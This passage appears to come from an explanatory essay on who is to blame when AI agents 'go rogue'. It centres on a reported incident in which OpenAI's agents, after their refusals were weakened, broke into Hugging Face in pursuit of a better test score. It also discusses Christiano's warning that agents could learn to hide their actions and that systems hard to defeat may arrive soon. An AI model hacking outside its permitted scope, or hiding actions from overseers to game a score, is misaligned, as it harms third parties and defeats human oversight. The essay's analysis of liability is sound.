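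Christiano thinks the same incidents are roughly what we would expect to see shortly before something very bad happens. He agrees with the sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, that the incidents are warnings, but disagrees with them about how much time is left. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he sees a real chance that systems humanity would struggle to defeat in a conflict will exist within six to 18 months. If agents learn to hide their actions before companies learn to contain them, the gradual warnings that Kapoor and Narayanan count on could stop.

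### Who is to blame when an agent "goes rogue"?

The words people use for these events affect whom they hold responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident", and headlines said its models had gone rogue. Hendrix reports that many observers saw OpenAI's description as an attempt to shift blame from the executives and engineers who set up the test. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel sums up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model."

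In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, says that the system apparently carried out the hack by itself, including the decision to target Hugging Face. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* describes some critics' contrary argument that agents have no agency, so there is nothing to worry about. A company that thinks of its agents as ordinary tools will prepare for misuse and malfunctions, but it may not prepare for an agent that finds an unguarded route to its goal.

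The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises a writer named Patel for describing the agents as a "civilization" whose members felt frustration, formed a conspiracy and sacrificed themselves for one another. Investigators who believed this might look for grievances when they should be examining how OpenAI graded the test. Some talk of goals is still useful, because describing the agents as trying to get a better score helps predict what they will do next.

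A company can be to blame for what its agents do even if nobody planned it, just as a dog's owner pays for a bite the owner never wanted. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI weakened its models' refusals and ran the models behind inadequate barriers. The models then broke into another company in search of a better score, though nobody had told them to break in.

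Responsibility is harder to assign when control passes gradually. If the budget system closes a library at step 5, saying that the system decided leaves out the people who gave it the budget, but saying that the council decided suggests that the current councillors could have kept the library open. Much of the responsibility belongs to the councillors who approved steps 3 and 4 without keeping enough trained staff. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't steer, but he is to blame for the crash because he kept driving when he knew he was tired.
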